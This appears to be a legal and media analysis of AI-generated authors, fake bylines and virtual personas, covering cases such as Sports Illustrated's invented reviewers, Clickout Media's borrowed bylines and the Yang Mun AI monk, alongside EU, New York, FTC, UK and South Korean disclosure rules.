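If Tlon published *Hypnocracy* for the first time in December 2026, with the same false author, the rule on text would apply, because a book about how Trump and Musk hold power surely informs the public on a matter of public interest. Colamedici's best-known defense, that the book is a work of art, would not help him much, because the lighter rule for artistic works covers deepfakes, not text.

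The editorial exemption would give him a better defense. He says he reviewed all the AI's contributions himself, and Tlon, as a company, can take responsibility for what it publishes. If it kept a record of the review and accepted that responsibility, it could probably sell the book without an AI label. The invented author would not change this, because Article 50 requires somebody to hold editorial responsibility but does not require that person's name on the cover. Tlon's own name was on *Hypnocracy* from the start, which would help it answer a regulator who objected that a publisher who invents an author and an agent is avoiding responsibility.

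Colamedici would have had to disclose the AI from the first day if he had pasted in the chatbots' text unread, or had posted the book on an anonymous website that nobody took responsibility for. A reveal in April would then have come three months too late. A realistic AI portrait of Xun would raise a separate question, because it is debatable whether a picture of someone who never existed "resembles existing persons."

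The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to ensure that somebody answers for a text, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how the text was produced. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* argues that a simple label wouldn't help that reader much either, because whole paragraphs of *Hypnocracy* mix the machine's output with Colamedici's revisions. An "AI-assisted" icon would have been accurate, but the cover could still have named a nonexistent philosopher from Hong Kong as the author. A buyer disappointed by that falsehood would do better to look to EU consumer law, which forbids sellers to mislead people about a product's main characteristics in ways likely to affect their decision to buy. The buyer would still have to explain why a false biography is worse than a pen name, which publishers have used for centuries without trouble.

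### False quotations under a real name

Unlike *Hypnocracy*, *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* has a real author, Steven Rosenbaum, but some of its quotations were fake. A week after the book came out on May 12, 2026, the New York Times reported that it contained more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotes. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who denied saying it and said it made her sound "like I have a stick up my butt."

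Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and said so in the acknowledgments. That was a better disclosure than anything in the first edition of *Hypnocracy*, but it did not help the people he misquoted. Such a disclosure also doesn't tell readers which quotations to distrust. Rosenbaum told the Times that his disclosure did not excuse the errors, "of which I take full responsibility," as Schaub reports for Kirkus Reviews. He also promised to review the text with his editors and correct future editions.

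Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* compares Rosenbaum to an author with a ghostwriter, who takes the credit and therefore carries the risk. If one of the people he misquoted sued, he and his publisher, not OpenAI or Anthropic, would have to defend the case. The piece also suggests that nobody checked the AI's work because checking every claim would have taken about as long as doing the research from scratch, leaving no reason to use AI.

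*Hypnocracy* also contains fabrications, but Heidemann and Tanaka can't complain that Colamedici misrepresented them. Swisher could complain about Rosenbaum's book, and she knew at once whom to blame. Using his real name did not make Rosenbaum's book more accurate, but it meant he had to respond within days, with his reputation at stake. Colamedici could let questions go to Xun for almost three months.

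European law might not have required a label on Rosenbaum's book either. If it had come out in the EU after August 2, 2026, he and his publisher could have claimed the same exemption as Tlon, since they had editors and accepted responsibility. Article 50 sets no standard for how thorough the human review has to be, so a regulator would have to decide whether a review that missed more than six false quotations counted.

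## Invented journalists: Sports Illustrated and Klara Indernach

Drew Ortiz, credited as an author in Sports Illustrated, was exposed in 2023 as an invented person. Unlike the people Rosenbaum misquoted, any reader who bought a bad volleyball on Ortiz's advice had no author to blame. That same year, the German tabloid site Express was publishing news under the name Klara Indernach, who was also invented. But Express disclosed in her profile that she was an AI, and her articles later included a link to a human editor.

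### The man who spent his life outdoors

According to his author page, Ortiz loved the outdoors and spent nearly every weekend camping, hiking or visiting his parents' farm. One review under his name included a warning that volleyball is hard to get into without a ball. On November 27, 2023, the technology site Futurism reported that it could find no trace of him elsewhere. His portrait was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces, which described him as a "neutral white young-adult male with short brown hair and blue eyes."

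That summer, Ortiz's page had begun redirecting to one for Sora Tanaka, a "fitness guru" whose picture came from the same website. A profile with no picture later replaced Tanaka's. Each time, the old reviews moved to the new name without an editor's note. None of them disclosed any use of AI, but they eventually carried a notice that a third party had created the content and that the magazine's editorial staff were not involved.

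All the profiles disappeared after Futurism sent questions to the Arena Group, the company that ran the magazine. Arena then said that a contractor, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the reviews and had assured it that humans wrote and edited them (Bauder, 2023, *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*, Associated Press). AdVon had made its writers use pen names, which Arena said it did not condone, and Arena ended the partnership. The chief executive's memo to the magazine's journalists repeated the public statement word for word, according to Awful Announcing, a sports media site that obtained it. The journalists' union said it was horrified.

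Arena fired its chief executive shortly afterward. It lost the rights to the magazine in early 2024 after missing a license payment, so the fake reviewers were at most part of its troubles.

Santa Clara University's *Authenticity in the AI content era will not come cheap* argues that the fake authors were a worse failure than the AI-generated text. AdVon's explanation doesn't address this criticism, because a pen name can protect a writer's privacy without a purchased portrait or an invented childhood on a farm. Those details suggested that Ortiz knew about outdoor equipment, and such knowledge is the main reason to trust a reviewer.

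### Did people write the reviews?

AdVon never disputed that the names were invented and the faces AI-generated, but it insisted that people had written the Sports Illustrated articles. Two people involved in making the articles told Futurism otherwise. In 2024, Futurism published a longer investigation based on AdVon's internal videos and interviews with its workers.

In one training video, a manager produced a complete buying guide by typing a headline, pasting in some Amazon links and clicking buttons such as "Generate Intro Paragraph." In another, she opened an article on yoga mats for *Yoga Journal*, credited to Damon Ward, one of the fake Sports Illustrated writers. Its source was listed as "AI." AdVon had first denied using AI for any publisher. After Futurism told the company about the buying guide video, AdVon said it used AI for partners who wanted it, and that Sports Illustrated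 was not one of them.

AdVon's lawyers offered the articles' editing histories as proof of human work. One history showed a review of about 2,200 words appearing between 5:04 and 5:09 a.m. A lawyer suggested that the writer had pasted it in from another program. Pasting would explain the speed whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and AdVon did not provide the original drafts.

The workers Futurism asked said nobody had tried the products, which matters more to someone choosing one. AdVon's founders also ran a second company that charged Amazon sellers for coverage in the same publications. The mistakes could be dangerous. Five microwave reviews under one name in a South Carolina newspaper drifted into discussing ordinary ovens and told buyers they could use aluminum foil.

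### How everyone could blame someone else

Arena blamed AdVon. AdVon cited its writers' privacy and said it gave publishers "explicit ethical control" over how much AI it used, but the owner of *Yoga Journal* said it had known nothing about any AI. The workers who cleaned up the drafts had the least say. They blamed the software and the lack of quality control, and one described the job as "just editing garbage." Some had started as writers, then took lower pay to correct the AI's drafts and write detailed feedback on them, and lost their jobs once the drafts improved.

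Each party probably told some of the truth, because each saw only part of the process. The publisher still bore the most responsibility. Readers trusted the reviews because Sports Illustrated's name was on them, and a manager at the founders' second company told sellers so in a promotional video. Arena could also remove the reviews at any time, and did so as soon as a reporter asked. By posting a notice that the editors were not involved, Arena told readers that nobody at the magazine had checked the advice. A news publisher that printed such a notice today would struggle to claim the EU's exemption for text under editorial responsibility.

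In an NPR interview carried by LAist, the Futurism reporter Maggie Harrison Dupré discussed AdVon's work beyond Sports Illustrated, for the Los Angeles Times, the Miami Herald and Us Weekly. McClatchy, which owns the Herald, deleted hundreds of AdVon pieces by at least 14 fake authors from more than 20 of its newspapers. Elsewhere, AdVon replaced some invented names with those of real people, two of whom appeared to be relatives of its chief executive. One of them told Futurism that she had written the reviews under a pen name.

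### Klara Indernach

Klara Indernach's initials, KI, are the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence. Express ran the persona itself, so it could not blame a contractor for her mistakes. A representative told The Audiencers, a trade site for publishers, that an editor checks each article before publication and refines it if necessary. Articles link to Klara's profile and to this "companion editor," so readers can report mistakes to him, whereas the AI research agent Aria Bloom had no responsible human behind her label.

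The editors complained at first that they had to rewrite everything. After Express trained the system on its archive, Klara's share rose to 11% of all articles and 8% to 12% of the site's traffic, depending on the season. At that scale, the editor's check is more important and harder to do well.

One can still object to the name Klara Indernach, because the initials hint at AI only to people who already know, and anyone skimming the page sees an ordinary woman's name. The technology site CNET had a similar problem in early 2023, when it credited 77 machine-generated articles to "CNET Money Staff." Bauder reports that readers could learn about the AI only by clicking on the name. CNET made its disclosures clearer after other publications wrote about the problem.

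A human name may also gain trust that readers would not give to software. Most German respondents in a 2025 survey considered news made by people more trustworthy than news made mainly by AI (Leibniz Institute for Media Research, *Trust in News Remains Stable*, 2025). But a separate byline also lets readers recognize AI articles and skip them. Schell (2024), in *Autonomie und Autorenschaft*, cites research in which people asked for this kind of choice. The byline "Express AI" would have given readers the same choice without needing a profile page to explain it.

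### When the newsroom is the one deceived

By 2026 fake journalists were also fooling the editors who published them. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such incidents, *AI in journalism*, for the British trade publication Press Gazette. The Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news site, admitted publishing an AI-written column by an author who did not exist. Nothing had seemed suspicious until an invoice arrived under a different name, since a real person had to collect the fee. *Wired* had caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way a year earlier.

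The list also includes real writers who used AI against the rules. The Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles because their author had edited them with ChatGPT. The New York Times printed a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, that was actually an AI's summary of his views. This did more direct harm than Crikey's breach because it attributed words to a politician that he hadn't said, but in both cases the newsroom knew which writer to ask. Press Gazette has since launched Made by Humans, a tool that Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*, presents as protection against publishing misleading AI content.

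Such tools don't help when a site's owner wants the fake authors. Clickout Media, a search-marketing company, buys established websites and fills them with articles that link to online casinos. Waugh (2026) reported in *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* that in February 2026 the company was replacing the staff of several gaming sites with AI personas. Some staff had to reapply for jobs training the personas. One persona, Brian Merrygold of VideoGamer, was billed as a "lifelong gamer at heart," but detection software rated his portrait, biography and articles as AI-generated. The site still promised that its team of experts spent hours testing each game.

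Merrygold's review of a new *Resident Evil* game reached Metacritic, which combines critics' scores. Metacritic deleted it, and its policy is to cut off any publication that submits an AI review until it has investigated. This was a penalty for a site that depends on its reputation. Insider Gaming reported that departing staff risked their severance pay if they talked about the layoffs, so the people who could have warned readers directly may have had to keep quiet.

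### Casino articles by a man who had left

Ben Touati, a real journalist, wrote for several Clickout sites, including Esports Insider, and refused to have AI write his articles. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) reports that the company revoked his access on March 9, 2026, and that his employment ended on March 23. On May 26 he looked at a site he had written for and found articles under his name that he had not written. Five had appeared by May 29, each published around 5 or 6 a.m.

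On June 2 Touati filed a claim under the GDPR, the European data protection law, for misuse of his personal information. Clickout replaced his name on the five articles with another writer's. That helped Touati but gave readers no reason to believe the new byline. In mid-July, the German Esports Insider site came back online with 28 casino articles under his name. Their last-updated dates ran from May 15 to July 14. Those dates don't show when the articles were first written, but Touati says he never wrote or edited any of them, and he had no access when they were updated.

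Clickout said that it uses AI "in tandem with human checks and edits." *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer’s byline* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Clickout also told Press Gazette it does not own Esports Insider, although several employees said it ran the site. Much of the site's other work now appears under "ESI Editorial Team," which names no individual. Touati had rarely spoken to senior managers and was paid through an online platform.

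Publishing under a borrowed name deceives readers, as an invented name does, but it also harms the name's owner. If Brian Merrygold, an invented author, recommends a bad casino, no real person's reputation suffers. Touati, a real person, had written marketing copy for online gambling and saw journalism as his way out. An editor considering hiring him may now search for his name and find 28 casino guides. He would get the complaints, and perhaps the first letter from a lawyer if an article defamed someone, but he couldn't correct the articles.

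Readers are also less likely to notice a false byline when it uses a real person's name. Futurism grew suspicious of Ortiz because he had no publishing history and his photo was for sale. Touati would pass both checks because he has a career and former colleagues who know him. But unlike an invented author, a real person can find the articles and object, and Touati's claim forced a change within weeks.

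Employed reporters can lose control of their bylines. McClatchy, which had deleted AdVon's fake authors two years earlier, now has a tool based on Claude that rewrites stories at different lengths and for different audiences. Some of its journalists must accept partial bylines on the results, according to *If they don’t have the ability in their contract* (spitevillage, 2026), a blog post that quotes press reports. AI Directory reports that journalists and their unions are protesting. The credit is partly true because the reporters gathered the facts, but they object to answering for sentences they did not write. Staff at The Sacramento Bee, a McClatchy paper, have made the same objection.

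### What newsrooms promise

Newsroom rules cover when to label AI text in more detail than who should sign it. Schell compared 13 sets of guidelines at the end of 2024 and found that they differ widely on when a label is necessary.

| Organization | When its guidelines call for an AI label on text |
|---|---|
| *Der Spiegel* (Germany) | When AI played a decisive role |
| dpa (German news agency) | When AI alone produced the content |
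| Associated Press | For machine translation, but not for AI summaries or headlines |
| Ringier (Swiss media group) | Not when AI was only an aid |
| ANP (Dutch news agency) | When the newsroom considers it appropriate |

*Der Spiegel* would probably label an article that an AI drafted and an editor reworked, but dpa might not. Nearly all the guidelines require an editor to review AI text before publication, but the labeling rules Schell quotes don't require outlets to name the editor. Schell also observes that the guidelines hardly mention the readers they are supposed to inform.

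German rules partly fill this gap. The German Press Council's code makes publications responsible for all their editorial content, including AI-generated material. German media law also requires news sites to name a responsible person in their imprint, the page that lists their legal details. A reader of Klara Indernach's articles would therefore have someone to write to even without the link to her companion editor.

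The Associated Press takes responsibility as an organization. It has automated some of its earnings reports since 2014. According to Bauder, it ends each automated story with a note that identifies the agency as the creator and names the suppliers of the technology and data. The Media Copilot, which published Abu-Fadel's article on Touati, goes further and names a person. It lists the article's author as The Copilot, "a generative AI writer," and Abu-Fadel as the editor.

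## AI people in advertisements: the New York synthetic performer law

Drew Ortiz recommended volleyballs on a page that looked like journalism. Companies also put AI-generated people in obvious advertisements. Viewers know who is paying for these ads, but they may not know that the person in the picture doesn't exist. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to tell them. The older federal rules on endorsements address what the invented person claims about the product, which is a more serious problem.

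### A model and an influencer

The August 2025 print edition of *Vogue* carried a two-page advertisement for the clothing brand Guess that featured an AI-generated model, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Models Now Appear in ‘Vogue’ Magazine* (2025). Guess paid for the pages, and the marketing agency Seraphinne Vallora generated the model. *Vogue* said that including the model was not an editorial decision. Several reports called it the first AI model in the magazine, but Dawn's *An AI model in Vogue?* (2025) points out that the Portuguese edition had featured one in June 2024.

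The page did carry a disclosure in small print: "Produced by Seraphinne Vallora on AI." The Aperture essay *Fashion Photography's AI Reckoning* concludes from this that Guess "wasn't trying to fool anyone." That may be true of Guess's intentions, but the line reads like a photographer's credit, and a reader who noticed it could still think the agency had used AI to retouch a photograph of a real woman. The model had no name, biography or opinions, so the main things a reader could get wrong were whether she existed and whether the dress would hang that way on a real body.

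Virtual influencers, invented characters with their own social media accounts, have all three. Aitana López is a pink-haired fitness enthusiast created in 2023 by The Clueless, an agency in Barcelona, after problems with human models and influencers had derailed some of its projects. The agency's staff meet every week to decide where she will go and which pictures to post. That year, the agency said she earned a little over €1,000 per advertisement, and she became the face of a sports supplement brand. The agency openly presents her as AI-generated, but says a well-known actor still wrote to ask her out. Someone who sees a single post could easily think she is real too, and might also assume that she takes the supplements.

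### What New York requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on December 11, 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) notes that on the same day the Trump administration unveiled an executive order aimed at preempting state AI rules. The law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), adds the new duty to a 1965 statute that makes it a misdemeanor for dealers to advertise goods without making clear that they are dealers.

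The law applies to a "synthetic performer," which has three elements:

- It is a digital asset that someone created, reproduced or modified by computer, using generative AI or a software algorithm. Realistic computer animation therefore counts too.
- Its makers intend it to look like a human performer giving a visual or audiovisual performance.
- Viewers can't recognize it as any identifiable real performer.

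The law applies to anyone who deals in a product or service and "produces or creates" an advertisement for it, in any medium. They must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer in the advertisement, but only if they have actual knowledge of it. A brand would not be in violation if its agency secretly replaced a hired actor with a generated one. The weakness of this test is that a brand is safer if it never asks its agency how it made the pictures.

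The law is also unclear about how the duty applies when one company commissions an advertisement from another. Seraphinne Vallora created the Guess model but doesn't sell dresses, and Guess, which does, could say that the agency produced the advertisement. The 1965 part of the statute avoids this problem because it also covers anyone who directly or indirectly "causes" an advertisement to appear, but the new part omits those words. A court would probably find at least one of the companies liable, but it would have to read "produces" broadly to hold the brand liable. Neumann (2026), in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, also warns businesses that several provisions remain open to interpretation.

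The law exempts audio advertisements and those that use AI only to translate a human performer's words into another language. It also exempts advertisements for films, television programs, video games and similar works if the synthetic performer's role in the advertisement is consistent with its role in the work. Newspapers, magazines, broadcasters, streaming services and billboard operators are not liable for carrying an unlabeled advertisement, so *Vogue* would not have been liable under the law.

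The law took effect on June 9, 2026, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. It names no enforcement agency and doesn't define a violation, which could mean one advertisement, one placement or one day. Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty* says that consumers cannot sue under the law and predicts that costs will rise quickly for companies that run many campaigns. No fine seems to be public yet.

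If Guess ran the same pages in New York today, the small-print credit would probably not be enough. Reed Smith thinks a disclosure must at least be noticeable, legible and understandable to reasonable consumers, and Guess did not state in its credit that the woman is artificial. But a $1,000 penalty is far less than two pages in *Vogue* cost, so a large brand is more likely to comply to protect its reputation than to avoid the fine.

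### Personas the law misses

The law covers synthetic performers that people can see, whether on a screen or a page. Audio advertisements are exempt, so a synthetic voice that recommends vitamins on a podcast needs no label, however human it sounds. An invented customer who appears only as a name under a written testimonial isn't giving a visual performance. It is less clear whether a still portrait next to the testimonial, such as a headshot like Ortiz's, would count as one.

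The definition also excludes deepfakes of identifiable performers, though other laws deal with them. *New York Governor Signs Bill Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Performers in Advertising*, from the 4As, the trade association of American advertising agencies, mentions New York's Fashion Workers Act, which restricts digital replicas of human models without their express consent.

The law also does not cover an AI persona that posts advice without advertising anything, so any label depends on the platform. An operator can therefore build an audience that believes the character is human, and must disclose that it is AI only when it starts to sell. Advertisements for the character's own courses should fall under the law, since a course is a service.

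The disclosure doesn't have to name whoever runs the persona. This matters less in an advertisement than in a news article, because the brand's name is usually on the ad, so a dissatisfied customer knows where to complain.

### When a persona counts as an endorser

New York's law doesn't cover whether a synthetic performer's claims are true. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against deceptive advertising, mainly handles that question and explains its approach in the *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). The Guides describe how the FTC applies the general federal ban on deceptive practices, but they are not law themselves, so the FTC must still show that a particular advertisement broke that ban.

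The FTC defines an endorsement as an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. Since 2023 the definition has included endorsers who only "appear to be" people. The FTC explained when it adopted the change that the wording covers virtual influencers, the writers of fake reviews, and nonexistent organizations that supposedly recommend a product.

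Not everyone who appears in an advertisement is an endorser. In one of the FTC's examples, an unfamiliar announcer praises a pain remedy in an ad. This is not an endorsement, because viewers understand that the announcer is speaking for the company that makes the remedy. The Guess model is probably not an endorser either, since she expresses no view and nobody knows who she is. But a famous golfer can endorse a brand of golf balls just by hitting them on camera. Aitana López is closer to the golfer, because her followers know her supposed habits and may think taking the supplement is one of them.

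The Guides include an example of a nonhuman endorser, a "dog influencer" with a large following. If a manufacturer sends the dog's owner coupons for a year's worth of food and asks for a mention, the resulting posts are endorsements. The FTC judges them by the arrangement between the manufacturer and the owner. That is a sensible way to treat a virtual influencer and its operator too, although a virtual influencer, unlike the dog, can't try the product.

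That difference matters because an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinions or experience. If an advertisement says or implies that the endorser uses the product, the endorser must actually have been using it when they gave the endorsement. An AI persona has no body, so any claim it makes to have used a cream, shampoo or supplement is false. It is less clear how the rule applies to pure opinions. If Aitana López calls a vanilla powder delicious, the persona has no honest opinion to express, but the statement doesn't describe an event that the FTC could show never happened.

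A second requirement applies even to human endorsers who tell the truth about themselves. An endorsement may not convey anything that would be deceptive if the advertiser stated it directly. If customers in an advertisement say that a treatment worked, the company needs adequate proof that it works, including scientific evidence where appropriate. The customers' stories don't count as that proof. Adding "Results not typical" rarely helps. When the FTC tested such disclaimers, people still took the results as broadly typical.

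The endorser's payment must also be disclosed if viewers wouldn't expect it, and the disclosure must be difficult to miss. A line on an influencer's profile page is not enough, because people who see only the post could miss it. They could miss a profile label identifying a character as AI for the same reason.

### Who is liable

Advertisers are liable for misleading or unsupported statements in their endorsements, even when the endorser is not. The FTC expects them to instruct endorsers, monitor them and act when they break the rules. Advertising agencies and similar intermediaries may be liable if they help create or spread an endorsement that they know or should know is deceptive. Human influencers may be liable on the same basis, for example if they falsely claim to have used a product.

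The Guides don't specify who is liable in place of an AI persona, but the operator is the natural candidate because it collects the fee. The operator also has fewer excuses than an agency that hires a human influencer, because a human can sincerely misremember when her rash went away, but the operator knows that its character never had a rash.

The FTC strengthened these rules with a regulation on reviews and testimonials that took effect on October 21, 2024. Unlike the Guides, it allows courts to impose civil penalties for knowing violations. FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template from December 2025, puts the maximum at $53,088 per violation and reproduces the text of the rule. A business may not write, create or sell a testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the person giving it exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. A company also may not spread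 such a testimonial about its own product if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false.

In its explanation of the rule, the FTC (2024) confirmed that "business" includes advertising agencies and endorsers who are in the business of selling testimonials. An operator who rents out a virtual influencer would fit that description. In their answers to businesses' questions, FTC staff say that the rule has no blanket prohibition on AI avatars and applies to an avatar's testimonial only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. They also say that the rule covers misrepresented experiences, not opinions, and that consumers cannot sue under it.

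### "This cream cleared my skin"

Nia is a hypothetical virtual influencer run by an agency. A cosmetics company pays the agency for a video in which Nia says, "I had eczema for years, and this cream cleared my skin in two weeks." The video shows generated before-and-after pictures of her face, with no disclosure that she is artificial or that the company paid.

Nia counts as an endorser because viewers are likely to think she is describing her own experience. She never had eczema and never used the cream, so the endorsement is false. The pictures make this worse by showing an improvement that never happened. The video also implies that the cream clears eczema, and the company needs scientific evidence for that whether or not Nia exists. Viewers should also have been told about the payment.

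The 2024 rule applies too, because the video misrepresents all three things the rule lists. The agency created the testimonial, and the company spread it. Since the company had deliberately hired a virtual influencer, it could hardly say that it didn't know. Both could face civil penalties.

In a similar example in the Guides, a human influencer tries a body lotion, believes it cleared up her eczema and tells her followers that it cures the condition. She is liable because she went beyond her own experience without a reasonable basis. The advertiser is also liable if it lacks evidence for the claim, even though it never suggested the claim to her. In Nia's case, the claim comes directly from the company, not from a person who sincerely but mistakenly believes it.

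Changing the video shows what a label can fix.

| Version of the video | New York's law | FTC rules | South Korea's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original words, no label | Violation | Deceptive | Violation, for the missing label and the false experience |
| Original words, with a prominent AI label | Complies | Company still needs evidence that the cream works; the personal story may still deceive | May still be unlawful |
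| Labeled Nia accurately reports a sound clinical trial | Complies | Acceptable if the payment is clear | Probably acceptable |
| Labeled Nia reads a real customer's true account | Complies | Acceptable if viewers know she isn't the customer and the result is typical or the typical result is disclosed | Probably acceptable if viewers know whose experience it is |

The second version is the most debatable under US rules. The company could argue that a large enough label makes Nia's story an obvious fiction, and the FTC does not treat an obviously fictional scene, such as two shoppers chatting about detergent in a commercial, as an endorsement. That argument might excuse "I had eczema for years," but it wouldn't excuse the message that the cream clears eczema, which viewers would then take as coming from the company.

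### Britain and South Korea

Britain has no general duty to label AI-generated people in advertisements. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the industry funds through a levy, applies the same test to AI as to any other technique: whether the advertisement misleads. Its code requires advertisers to hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine, unless it is obviously fictitious, and to have contact details for the person who gave it. Nia's testimonial would break this rule because she is not a real person whose eczema cleared.

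The Authority cannot impose fines, but it gets advertisements withdrawn, publishes its rulings and can refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law. Since April 2025, however, a new consumer law has banned fake reviews and allowed the Competition and Markets Authority to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

South Korea requires advertisers to label virtual people. Its Fair Trade Commission had recognized four kinds of endorser (consumers, celebrities, experts and organizations), and on June 1, 2026 it added a fifth, virtual persons created with AI or similar technology. According to Chambers' *KFTC Amends Regulations and Guidelines on AI-Related Advertising*, a blog post must now include a statement such as "Includes virtual person" in its title or at the beginning of the text, and a photo or video must show the words "Virtual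 Person" close to the figure for as long as it is visible. These rules are much more precise than New York's requirement to disclose "conspicuously," and the Guess credit would clearly fail them.

The Korean duty is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to endorsements and testimonials. A synthetic model who wears the clothes without speaking would need a label in New York but might not need one in South Korea. In December 2025, the Korean government had announced a broader plan to require labels on all AI-generated advertisements, after a surge in deepfakes impersonating experts and celebrities, according to OECD's *South Korea Imposes Labeling Rules on AI-Generated Deceptive Ads* (2025).

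Kim (2026) reports in *Don't Be Fooled by AI Doctors... Ads Must Now Label 'Virtual Figures'* that under Korea's guidelines, a labeled advertisement can still be misleading if it presents a recommendation as based on real use when it isn't. The Korean law firm BKL explained the reasoning in *AI Virtual Personas in Advertising* (2026), when the rules were still a draft. A virtual persona has no physical existence, so "I tried it myself" may mislead people whatever the label. A paid post by such a character therefore needs two disclosures, one for the payment and one for the AI, and it must not invent an experience.

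The regulator has said it will monitor advertisements and seek corrections, and it set up a dedicated team in March 2026. In July, Hungarian authorities reported in NATCP's *Consumer protection authorities around the world have investigated the activities of influencers* (2026) that they had taken part in an international sweep of influencers, including creators of virtual and AI-based content.

### The industry's case against blanket labels

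The 4As, the association of American advertising agencies, opposed New York's bill. It argued that the bill would burden brands and agencies, discourage creative and technical innovation, and inject "compliance uncertainty into the advertising process" (Huamani, 2026, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*). The state's broadcasters welcomed the exemptions that legislators added but still thought the definition of a synthetic performer was too broad.

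Their best argument is that the duty to disclose depends on whether an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, not on whether it misleads anyone, as Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) observes. A generated passerby in the background of a car commercial may need a label, while a real actor in a white coat who makes false claims about toothpaste doesn't, though the FTC could act against the company. Advertisers who want to avoid all risk may put the same notice on everything, and viewers would then learn to ignore it.

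Supporters reply that people need to know whether what they are seeing is real before they can judge it. The bill's official justification, which the law firm MSK quotes, says that synthetic performers without notice undermine people's ability to "accurately distill fact from fiction." Hochul calls the requirement a "simple, honest disclosure." Deception law is also slow, because a regulator must find the advertisement and show that it misled people, usually after many of them have bought the product. A label informs them while they are still deciding whether to buy.

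The law's biggest supporter was SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which helps explain its design. A union wants the public to know whenever a company has used a computer in place of a performer, even if the advertisement is truthful. That interest is legitimate but different from protecting shoppers from false claims. A law written only for shoppers would probably have looked more like Korea's.

The agencies are right about the uncertainty, since the law doesn't define "conspicuously" or what counts as a violation. Their complaint about the burden is weaker, because Guess had already printed a line about AI on its pages, and a readable "This model is AI-generated" would have taken little more space. If advertisers fear that such a line would put customers off, customers evidently care whether the person is real, which is a good reason to tell them. Legislators could address most of the remaining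 objection by exempting background figures and specifying, as Korea does, where the label must go.

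## An AI-generated monk who sells healing: Yang Mun

Yang Mun is an AI-generated character who gives advice on Instagram about grief, anxiety and forgiveness. He appears as an elderly Chinese monk with a shaved head and an orange robe. The Guess model advertised another company's clothes, but Yang Mun is the brand for his own e-books and healing program. They are sold through a website that has assured buyers he is real.

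### A following of millions and a shop

The accounts appeared on Facebook and TikTok in October 2025 before growing on Instagram, according to Rude Vulture's *Ai ‘Monk’ Got 2.4M followers in just 3 Months*. By January 2026 Yang Mun had two Instagram profiles, with 2.5 million and 1 million followers, and a Facebook page with 1.4 million, according to EBU Spotlight's *Yang Mun*, an investigation by the European Broadcasting Union's fact-checking network. Stagg, a cofounder of the Buddhism & AI Initiative who used to plan digital marketing for meditation organizations, notes in *Is Yang Mun Real?* that the larger Instagram profile had 400,000 more followers than the Dalai Lama's.

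In a typical video, Yang Mun sits cross-legged in a candlelit temple and tells viewers that most of their suffering comes from resisting what happens to them. He sometimes calls them "my child." Three experts reviewed the videos for Columbia News Service's *Millions Found Comfort in a Buddhist Monk. But He Was Never Real* (2026) and found generic wellness talk that wasn't based on any Buddhist scripture.

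The website sold e-books with titles such as *Time to Heal*, along with a "30-Day Healing Journey," for about $10 to $50 before tax. According to the website, more than 7,000 people had bought an e-book and hundreds more had chosen a more expensive package. At those prices, 7,000 sales would have brought in between $70,000 and $350,000, but only the seller knows whether the number is right. The package cost $61.45 at checkout, and EBU Spotlight found its description vague.

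The investigators also looked at the few customers who had left reviews. Detection software rated one five-star reviewer's portrait 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. A real customer could have uploaded it, but if the seller invented the customer, the US rule against fake testimonials would apply.

### "Is Yang Mun real?"

The website gave inconsistent answers about whether Yang Mun was real. One page said he was, because he "represents a real wellness philosophy," and claimed that the site used only "voice enhancement tools." Another called him a real teacher with years of practice. The "About" page that Stagg read said he was a real person and that AI tools translated his voice because English was not his native language. A blog post on the site, quoted in The Federal's *Why the rise of AI-powered spiritual leaders has raised questions of trust*, said there was no AI persona and no fictional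 character.

In a video, Yang Mun also said that he was born in a Chinese village in 1939 and moved to Kansas at the age of eight. Someone who had lived in Kansas since the 1940s probably wouldn't need an AI to translate him into English.

EBU Spotlight checked the videos with SynthID, Google's tool for detecting the invisible watermark that its AI software puts into images and video. It found that the visuals were generated with Google's AI, so the claim about voice enhancement was false. The watermark doesn't identify who wrote the words, so a real teacher could still have been behind the generated face. The creator's own boast on X is better evidence against that: "No real face. No studio. No team. Just a generated character," as quoted in Dazed's *Can AI gurus answer our most burning spiritual questions?* (2026).

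### The man behind the monk

Reporters identified the operator as Shalev Hani, a marketer in Israel who calls himself a "Digital Creator & AI Storyteller." EBU Spotlight started from a paid press release about Yang Mun that a firm called Shalev.H Marketing issued in December 2025. It then found an old copy of Hani's LinkedIn profile that listed him as Yang Mun's creator, a detail that had since been removed. Hani replied that he was not the right person to comment on the character's background and did not want to take part in media discussions. A reader later commented under the article that small print at the bottom of the site's contact page named Hani as one of two operators. Customers could therefore have found his name, but only after reading several assurances that the monk was real.

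On X, the creator was much more open. Virtual Humans, a website about computer-generated influencers, quotes a January 2026 post in which "Shalev H" said he was behind the character. He listed tools including ChatGPT for the scripts, Google's Nano Banana for the pictures, ElevenLabs for the voice and HeyGen for lip-syncing. He wrote that anyone could use them and that the money came from the story.

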